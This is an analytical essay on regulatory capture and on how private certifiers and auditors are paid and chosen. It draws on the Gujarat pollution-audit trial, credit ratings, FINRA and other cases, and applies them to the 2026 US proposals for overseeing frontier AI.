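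The effect of comments on final rules is also uncertain. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Yackee and others finding that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence. They also cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they referred to comments. Agencies may mention a comment mainly to protect themselves in court.

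Companies also reach officials through lobbying and election spending. According to figures cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. In the same year, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry. Election spending has since become larger and more open. Birhane and colleagues report that Elon Musk, whose businesses include an AI developer, gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election. They also report that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies.

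Spending of this kind shows that companies think policy is worth influencing, but it is much weaker evidence that they get what they want. Musk also makes rockets and cars, so only part of that $250 million can have been about AI. In early 2024, donations came up as an important channel in only four of Wei's interviews, but that finding looks dated given the sums donated since.

### Whether safety rules are especially easy to capture

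Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture because the subject is technical, the stakes are high and a few large companies dominate. Surveys also find wide public support for regulating AI, so a rule presented as a safety measure is likely to start with public support, whatever its effect on smaller developers. Metcalf worries that powerful organisations will use such rules to enrich themselves unjustly.

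Companies can come to steer their regulators even when everyone involved is sincere about safety. The think tank R Street compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in the old story of bootleggers and Baptists. Both groups supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers because a ban was good for business. The theory explains how a coalition might form, but it can't show that a rule is bad, because a sensible safety rule would also raise someone's profits.

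Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use the language of safety to avoid binding rules altogether. One of the three practices they examine is releasing models openly, which can bring exemptions. Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software outside the AI Act, and the final law exempts it except in certain uses, such as those the Act classes as high-risk. This exemption gives companies a reason to call a model open-source even when that label is disputed, as it is for Meta's Llama. Another practice is automated alignment, in which AI systems help to train or supervise other AI systems to behave well. This can make it harder to say which person is liable when something goes wrong.

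Companies treat evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, as rigorous when they promise to add safeguards once the tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level. But when legislators propose binding rules, companies reply that the science of testing is too young. Anthropic argued this in 2024 when it urged California not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". The two positions can be consistent, because a test can be good enough for a company that revises its policy every few months and still be too unstable for a statute that takes years to amend. Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless or the companies dishonest. If the concern is sincere, though, companies should become more willing to accept binding rules as testing improves. If they keep opposing such rules on new grounds, that would support Yew and Judge's reading.

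Ball (2025) proposes competing private certifiers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, and doubts that developers are the main danger. Ball writes that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules that keep out rivals. Ball argues that a powerful central regulator would instead attract everyone whose income AI threatens, including teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies. They could press for rules that make AI less useful, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review any output that competes with the profession's work. Ball cites a Nevada bill with such a provision.

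Ball's point about other interests is strong and follows directly from Stigler, since professions with protected incomes have concentrated gains to defend, just as the railways did. The claim about lobbying has less support. It rests mainly on the example of Amazon, which grew by working around existing antitrust law. It also addresses only half the concern, because a company that never asks for a barrier to entry can still lobby to weaken a safety rule.

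California's SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to document and review a narrow class of advanced models. Large parts of the technology industry fought it hard, as the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes. That fits Ball's view that these companies don't seek regulation to protect themselves. But the bill applied only to the largest companies, so it would have done little to keep small competitors out, and opposition to it is weak evidence of how large companies would treat a rule that did. One of Wei's interviewees suggested a more likely route, in which a large company supports turning its existing practices into law. Complying then adds little to that company's costs, while its competitors have to catch up.

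Dickinson concludes from the risk of capture that legislatures should mostly rely on general law, such as liability for harm and the law against fraud, instead of writing new rules for each technology. General law has fewer special provisions to fight over. But it usually applies after the damage is done, which is a serious drawback when the harm might be catastrophic.

### Telling capture from honest agreement

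Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), think that scholars and journalists allege capture far more often than they prove it. Agreement between a company and an agency doesn't prove capture, because the company may be right. Carpenter says that anyone alleging capture should show three things: what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately brought this about, which evidence of lobbying only partly shows.

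Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence makes regulation worse but the public still benefits from it. Abolishing the regulator makes sense only in strong capture. Their book discusses remedies for weak capture, such as paid representatives for consumers, outside review of an agency's work and a wider mix of expertise among its staff. Wei and colleagues recommend similar measures for AI, including more technical staff in government and research funding that doesn't come from industry.

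A company can also benefit from alleging regulatory capture. *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes firms that complain of capture to block a rule they dislike. A developer that says a safety law would only help its larger rivals may be correct, but it has an interest in saying so even if it is wrong.

Capture is easiest to detect when the independent evidence goes against the company's interest. Suppose an agency makes 20 decisions about a company, and reviewers with no industry funding judge each one from the same file. In 16 of them, the reviewers reach the answer the company wanted. Where the agency agreed, those decisions don't show whether it is honest or captured, since either kind of agency would have approved. In the other four, an honest agency should mostly rule against the company. It should also make some mistakes against the company, by being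 too strict in a few of the 16. Errors that all favour the company are a warning sign, but four cases are too few to settle the matter, since an agency that tossed a coin for each would side with the company on all four about 6% of the time.

Another test is how an agency responds when a company drops its support for a rule because its business has changed. If the evidence on safety is the same, an honest agency has no reason to follow. An agency that soon reverses itself anyway probably took its original view from the company.

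Both tests require a record of what the agency knew and when. They are bad at detecting technical dependence, because reviewers who see the same incomplete file will make the same mistake as the agency. Agenda-setting is even harder to detect, because there is no decision to review when nobody proposed a rule.

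## Private certifiers: who pays them, who picks them and whether competition helps

A regulator that can't examine a product itself may require the company to hire an outside inspector. The company usually chooses and pays the inspector, so an inspector who reports a problem risks losing the client. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems in American industries, cites research showing that drivers who can choose their inspector pick a lenient one and tend to abandon emissions-testing stations that fail their cars.

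The risk of getting caught pushes the other way. An inspector who cares only about money will report the truth if

q × L > F

where q is the chance that someone discovers a false report, L is what discovery would cost the inspector, and F is the future profit that an honest report would lose. If a client is worth $250,000 in future profit and discovery would cost the inspector a licence worth $2 million, lying pays unless the chance of discovery is above 12.5%. Most inspectors probably have scruples as well. But a company that can choose among twenty inspectors needs only one without them.

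Selling other services to the same client raises F. Arthur Andersen sold consulting as well as audits to the energy company Enron, which overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Familiarity with a client can also make inspectors lenient, even without a financial motive. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that inspectors went easier on firms they had inspected before. The drawback of replacing inspectors often is that new ones lack what their predecessors learned about a complicated client.

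### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these incentives change what inspectors report comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to test a different way of choosing and paying auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

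Since 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. Private auditors visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditing teams had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for false reports, or cut off water and electricity to a plant that submitted no audit.

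But the plants hired and paid the auditors, and competition had pushed the price below the cost of doing the work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, auditors were presumably skipping some measurements and making up the readings.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

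1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

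Random assignment and the pool bring F in the formula close to zero, because the plant can no longer reward or punish the auditor. Repeat readings raise q, and paying auditors well for work they could lose raises L.

To compare the two systems, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the old one, without warning the auditors. For suspended particulate matter, the small particles and droplets in smoke, auditors under the old system reported only 7% of plants over the legal limit, whereas the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously between 75% and 100% of the limit.

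| Measure | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors put within the limit, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution when the plant wasn't paying them, so better auditors don't explain the change.

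Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Capping the readings from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system roughly halves the difference. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

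Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up much, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because honest reports changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

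The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Higher fees alone would probably have failed, because an auditor whom nobody checks can pocket the extra money. Reported pollution jumped at plants in the new system when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the accuracy pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors. They tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

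Repeat checks worked because a second team could take the same reading at the same chimney and compare it with a fixed limit. No such limit exists for judging how well an AI developer manages its risks, so two honest inspectors may disagree. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply even a fixed health code.

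### Ratings, aircraft and implants

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. From the 1970s, American regulators wrote these ratings into financial rules, for example by letting firms hold less capital against highly rated bonds. A bond without a good rating lost many potential buyers, so most issuers needed a rating. In the same decade the agencies began charging issuers instead of investors. A bank packaging mortgages into securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary view, then pay only for the rating it liked.

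In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported that 83% of those securities were later downgraded.

Some of this was honest error, since many people who earned nothing from ratings also failed to expect house prices to fall nationwide. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that point to the conflict of interest. One compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The other study found that, within a single agency, staff who monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the team closer to the business side.

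In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to demand payment from issuers up front. That makes it more expensive for issuers to shop for ratings, but they still choose the agency.

Boeing did much of its own certification. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve new aircraft in the United States, but it lets some of a manufacturer's employees make many of the required findings on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and some FAA officials who needed to know did not learn of the change. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

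Boeing had a financial reason to present the software as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of responding Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure, according to a 2020 report by a House of Representatives committee.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of leading AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) take the crashes as a warning against self-certification. The warning seems right, but delegation alone can't explain the crashes, because the FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer. Delegation becomes more dangerous when the regulator no longer has the staff or the information to notice a bad finding.

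The case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) is different because its certifier seems to have been deceived rather than bought. PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. It paid its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, to check its quality system and design file. TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always announcing the visit in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

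The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that the law had not generally required notified bodies to make surprise visits or test products themselves. They had to investigate further only if evidence suggested a problem. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. EU rules now require an unannounced audit at least once every five years, far less checking than the Gujarat auditors faced.

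Laboratory tests on implants taken from hospital shelves could have exposed PIP. Having an independent body pay the inspectors would not have been enough by itself, because even an honest inspector who sees only prepared paperwork will approve it. With the mortgage ratings, however, a large part of the problem was that issuers could choose the agency.

### A self-regulator that firms cannot choose

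American stockbrokers pay for their main inspector but can't choose a different one. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds to write and enforce the industry's rules. Almost every firm that sells securities to the American public must join. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and gets most of its money from them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA closely. It must approve most of FINRA's rule changes, and it can inspect FINRA and overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

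FINRA risks little by offending any one member, since a broker can't take its fees elsewhere. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, its largest penalty at the time. The industry as a whole still has influence over FINRA through seats on its board and the jobs that firms can offer its staff.

FINRA has a weaker record with investment bankers, who advise companies on mergers and share sales. Andrew Tuch, a law professor, examined its disciplinary actions in *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers* (2014) and found that it rarely sanctioned these bankers. They could be behaving well, or their corporate clients could prefer to sue or take their business elsewhere. FINRA could also be concentrating on brokers who cheat ordinary savers, who are more likely than companies to complain to it. The low number of sanctions doesn't show which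 explanation is right, but it does suggest that a self-regulator may be strict with one part of its industry while leaving a richer part mostly alone.

Several proposals would copy FINRA for AI, but its compulsory membership is hard to reproduce. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems once they are in use, points out that a voluntary body can bind its members but not companies that stay out. Such a body also can't bind people who modify freely downloadable models.

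### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, have proposed a system called regulatory markets. The government sets targets, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and licenses several private regulators to meet them. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators, but it can choose which one and can switch. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better and cheaper methods of checking, including some that use AI.

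Competition among certifiers would also limit the excess profit that a sole certifier could collect. In Gujarat, though, competition pushed the price below the cost of taking the measurements. Clients who care only about passing will reward certifiers that spend less on checking.

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) tested ways a government might pay private regulators to prevent this. In their game-theoretic model, a regulator decides whether to invest in good testing. AI companies see its choice, then decide whether to take precautions or race ahead without them. Regulators and companies gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most.

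Suppose that good testing costs a regulator an extra $1 million and that the government pays $1.2 million per company. The government could pay a bounty only when the regulator catches unsafe behaviour. Or it could pay every time unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. The table shows what regulators earn if companies behave safely only when someone is watching and a lax regulator never catches anyone.

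| Payment rule | Careful regulator | Lax regulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounty for catching unsafe behaviour | −$1 million | $0 |
| Payment unless the regulator misses unsafe behaviour | +$0.2 million | $0 |

The bounty fails because good testing scares companies into behaving safely, and the careful regulator then has nobody to catch. It stops investing, and the companies go back to cutting corners. Under the vigilant incentive, the regulator earns money for keeping companies safe. Careful testing pays if

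g > (r_L − r_H) / (1 − p²)

where g is the government's payment, r_L and r_H are the profits of a lax and a careful regulator before that payment, and p is the chance that a lax regulator catches an unsafe company anyway. With p at zero, g only has to exceed the $1 million cost of good testing. With p at one half, it has to exceed about $1.33 million, because a lax regulator would sometimes keep the payment through luck.

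Even then, some regulators in the model become complacent and unsafe behaviour returns for a while. A single government regulator equally able to detect problems is better at preventing unsafe behaviour where the risks justify caution, but it also slows companies down where the risks are small. Bova and colleagues conclude that the market strikes a better balance when nobody knows how large the risks are. That result depends on assuming that the government regulator always checks equally hard, whatever it learns.

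Because the model matches companies with regulators, it also leaves out the most important danger with private certifiers, which is that they could win clients by being lenient. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that in a real market companies would probably pay more to regulators they expect to be favourable. Their result is good evidence against bounties, but it provides little evidence about companies shopping for lenient certifiers.

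The vigilant incentive also requires the government to discover what the private regulator missed. Engineering colleges did this job in Gujarat, and it takes expertise. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that successful private regulation could stunt the growth of that expertise in government. The paper also notes that private regulation can work better when the government might step in. That threat depends on the government knowing what to do.

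### Ball's penalty for choosing a lenient certifier

Ball builds on Hadfield and Clark's idea but makes participation voluntary. A government commission would license several private bodies to certify AI developers and audit them once a year. In return, a certified developer could not be sued for harm that its customers cause by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

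To keep certifiers from competing to be lenient, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence. All developers certified by that body would then lose their legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Ball expects this to make developers avoid certifiers with a reputation for being lax.

The threat of revocation deters developers from using a lenient certifier only if it is likely enough to be carried out. Suppose that a lenient certifier saves a developer $20 million a year and that losing its protection from lawsuits would cost the developer $500 million. The developer has a financial reason to avoid that certifier only if the chance of revocation is above 4% a year. That chance may be lower if most of the industry uses the same certifier, because revoking its licence would expose every large developer to lawsuits at once and the commission might hesitate.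 Developers could then be safer using the same certifier as everyone else, which is the opposite of what Ball intends. A cap on each certifier's market share would help.

Ball also suggests limiting certifiers' financial ties to AI companies and the share of their staff who come from the industry. These measures address personal conflicts of interest, but even a certifier with a fully independent staff still needs AI companies as clients.

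### One certifier, many certifiers or a pool

Suppose that three certifiers approve unsafe products 5%, 10% and 40% of the time, and that companies know these rates. Suppose also that an established company secretly controls one certifier and uses it to block a newcomer's safe product. A government could use only the strictest certifier, let companies choose among the three, or assign one at random and pay it from a shared fund.

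| Arrangement | Unsafe products approved | Chance that the newcomer is blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One strict certifier | 5% | 100% if the rival controls it |
| Three certifiers, company chooses and pays | 40% | 0% |
| Three certifiers, random assignment and pooled pay | 18% | 33% |

Letting companies choose their certifier is the best protection against one that abuses its power to refuse, because they can go to another. It is also the worst protection against lax approval, because they can pick the certifier most willing to approve them. A single certifier guards better against lax approval as long as it stays honest, but companies it unfairly refuses have no alternative. If an established company controls that certifier, it can block rivals and get its own unsafe products approved.

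The pool lies between the two on both counts. A right to a second opinion would help the newcomer, because the company controls only one of the three certifiers. But it would also give unsafe products a second chance to pass. If the certifiers' mistakes are independent, drawing a second certifier at random raises the share of unsafe products that pass from 18% to about 35%.

These figures make the pool look worse than it is because they treat each certifier's strictness as fixed. In Gujarat, pooled payment and repeat checks made the same auditors stricter. With enough checking, the certifier that approves 40% of unsafe products would have to improve or leave.

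Certifiers' dependence on their clients is a bigger problem in frontier AI than it was in Gujarat. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so an auditor could survive losing one, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues argue that private auditing would stop any single institution from controlling the oversight of AI. That benefit shrinks if all the auditors depend on the same few customers. But Duflo and colleagues think that a market with a few large auditors can encourage honesty, because each has a valuable reputation to protect. They add that reputation isn't enough without oversight, as recent American experience shows.

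Money for a pool could come from a levy on the industry, fees from businesses that use AI in risky settings, or insurers. Insurers have a reason to want accurate reports because they pay when things go wrong. Brundage and colleagues list all these options but recommend none, because there is so little evidence on how they perform.

### Who watches the certifiers

The Gujarat arrangement is rare. Raji and colleagues compared ten third-party audit systems in the United States. In six, covering products such as organic food and children's toys, the audited company chooses and pays a private auditor. In the other four, including those for nursing homes and clinical trials, the regulator uses public inspectors. None of the ten has a regulator that picks and pays private auditors.

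Raji and colleagues favour having a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or paying auditors from a central fund. They also want an oversight board to set standards, discipline bad auditors and decide whether auditors may sell other services to their clients. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors".

Both proposals are modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the board makes bad audits more likely to be discovered but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Raji and colleagues cite research finding that its inspections drove some weaker auditors out of the market. Another study they cite found better audits from firms the board could inspect than from those it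 couldn't, most of them auditors of foreign companies. The two groups may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

An oversight board or a payment pool also creates a new office worth capturing, because whoever controls it can decide which certifiers keep their licences, how much they earn and how closely their work is checked. Random assignment removes one source of influence, since an official can't send a favoured company to a friendly inspector. In the Gujarat trial, the researchers drew the lots and raised the money themselves, so it doesn't show what happens when a politician's appointee runs the pool.

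The accounting board shows how close that political control can be. The SEC appoints its members and can remove them. It removed the board's chair in 2021, a few months after the presidency changed parties. In 2025, after the presidency had changed parties again, a later chair resigned at the request of the SEC's new chairman.

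## Who would control the bodies being built to certify frontier AI

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the accounting board yet. In 2026, American companies and officials proposed several ways to check the most capable models, and the only two in operation by early December were voluntary. Control over such a body can come from paying for it, writing its tests, setting the threshold at which its rules apply to a model, deciding who may audit, blocking a release or hearing appeals. The plans give these powers to different people, and most leave at least one unassigned.

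### The American plans so far

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and called for a government agency modeled on the FAA. Developers would have to submit models for testing and audit, and the government could block or reverse a release. Anthropic's accompanying framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, as well as models from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases*. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, and that policymakers would still have to build much of what the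 plan relies on.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July. Industry would provide most of its funding, and the federal government would oversee it. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily share models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

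Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. According to Eastland and Cook, in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, the new watchdog would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and banks and technology companies would help set the watchdog's standards. Officials had not decided who would fund it, what it would test or what the SEC would do.

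Fortune (2026) says the SEC was chosen because no other federal agency has explicit power from Congress to oversee self-regulatory organisations, but Congress gave the futures and energy regulators similar powers over bodies in their own industries. The SEC's authority over FINRA comes from securities law, and an AI model is not a security, so making the scheme compulsory would probably take a new statute.

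The plan was drafted as an executive order, which had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* and Hess (2026), *US still pinning down AI approach*. It was the second such order to fail that year. In May the investor David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, persuaded President Trump to drop an order that would have required a longer government review of models, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*.

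Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then went ahead without the government. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they plan to launch the body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and decide what qualifications outside auditors need. In late September, the founders were still debating whether it should run tests itself. Some of them think the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, lacks the resources to examine frontier models thoroughly, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The White House had told the three companies to find consensus in the industry before the government would get involved.

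That consensus does not exist. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

The government runs one scheme of its own. Under an executive order from June 2026, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models" (The National Law Review, *The Trump AI Executive Order*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials had finished the framework by early August.

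The other working arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the administration's new term for AI. Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, the AI developer that belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control:

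1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA reported only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the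 January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The table sets these arrangements side by side. The entries for Amodei's agency assume that it would work much as the FAA does.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who writes the tests | Who sets the threshold | Who approves auditors | Who can refuse release | Who hears appeals |
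| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's agency | Government | The agency | Law, by computing power or company size | The agency | The agency | Courts |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly industry | The body, at first with developers' advice | The body | Not stated | Nobody at first, later the body | Not stated |
| Treasury-backed watchdog (stalled) | Undecided | Undecided, with banks and AI companies helping to set standards | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | The SEC, if it copies FINRA |
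| Standards Authority (planned) | Not announced | Standards from the authority, tests by outside groups | Not announced | The authority | No announced power | Not announced |
| Government preview (in operation) | Government | Government, in secret | NSA director | No auditors | Nobody | No formal refusal to appeal |
| White House accord (in operation) | Each company | Each company and its auditor | None, since it covers whoever signed | Nobody | The company itself | No formal refusal to appeal |

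### Money and access

Under the accord, each company picks and pays its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single way of testing. No second team repeats the work. The auditor's report may still give the board committee a reason to act, because directors who ignore a written warning could face a lawsuit from shareholders.

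A voluntary standards body has a different weakness because its funders can leave. If the three founders each paid a third of the Standards Authority's budget, a founder that disliked a test could leave and take a third of the money with it, and the authority would know this when it wrote the test. Brokers can't threaten FINRA this way, because they have to belong to it. Hassabis's standards body would face this threat from its funders during its voluntary stage, when it would write its first tests.

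The companies also choose the first leaders. According to Asianet Newsable, the working group considered Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser, for chief executive. Its possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing body and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. His case shows how hard it is to find people who know frontier AI well and have no tie to a developer.

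The most detailed advice on design comes from three think-tank fellows, two of them at the Council on Foreign Relations. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings. They would split the work into specifications, shared testing equipment and evaluation, each financed separately. Only money from outside the industry would pay for the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The industry would pay for the testing equipment, which every evaluator could use.

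Funding the standard with neutral money would protect it from the companies that must meet it, but the proposal doesn't say where that money should come from. Congress could provide it but could also withdraw it, and foundations in this field often have strong views about AI. Separating the people who write the standard from those who apply it would still help, since a company that wanted a lenient result would have to influence both groups.

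FINRA's rules require more public members than industry members on its board. Nguyen and colleagues think this balance may not last because public members' interests can change, a problem they call "composition drift". For example, a professor who joins a board may later consult for a developer.

Nguyen and colleagues write that even an independent evaluator needs access to the models, which developers currently grant one release at a time, at their own discretion and under non-disclosure agreements. In September Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. That goes further than the usual arrangement, but it is one company's promise, which Anthropic can withdraw.

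A body with wide access to every developer's unreleased models would become a prime target for foreign spies, and its findings might themselves be national secrets. Nguyen and colleagues fear that it could turn into an arm of the intelligence services without those services' usual protections. A board member who works for one developer could also learn what its rivals are about to release, unless the rules keep test results from the board.

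They also warn that allied governments will hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, and that the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy. They add that the science is unsettled, because models soon score close to the maximum on a test, and a certificate issued in March may be of little use in judging a system that its developer changed in May.

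### The threshold decides who needs approval

Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities. The standards body would set the threshold, using scores on a set of benchmarks that it would update regularly. This is a considerable power, because AI improves so fast that the kinds of models that once scored far below a fixed threshold soon exceed it.

Suppose the line for needing approval is a score of 80. The leading developers' models score 85 and a start-up's model scores 70, so only the leaders need approval. A year later the leaders score 95 and the start-up scores 85. If the line stays at 80, the start-up now needs approval. If the body moves the line to 90, the start-up doesn't need it, although its model is as capable as the ones that needed approval a year earlier.

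There are legitimate reasons both for keeping the threshold fixed and for moving it. If a score of 85 means that a model can help someone build a weapon, that is true no matter who made the model, and the threshold should stay where it is. If defences have improved in the meantime, it makes sense to move it. But the leading developers benefit from a fixed threshold because it puts their closest competitors through the same process, and someone who wanted to burden those competitors could make exactly the same safety argument.

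Anthropic's proposed limit on computing power would also catch more companies as computers get cheaper, although only a legislature or an agency could change it. Company revenue is easier to defend as a test of who can afford the process, but it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Anthropic's framework therefore covers a model if either the computing power or the company's size is above the threshold.

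Under the June order, the NSA director sets the threshold in secret. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just below the threshold, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing whether the director treats similar models alike. This does limited harm while the scheme remains voluntary.

### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. A joint decision to delay new models comes close to such an agreement, even if the companies only want more time for safety tests. In September 2026 Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development and wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

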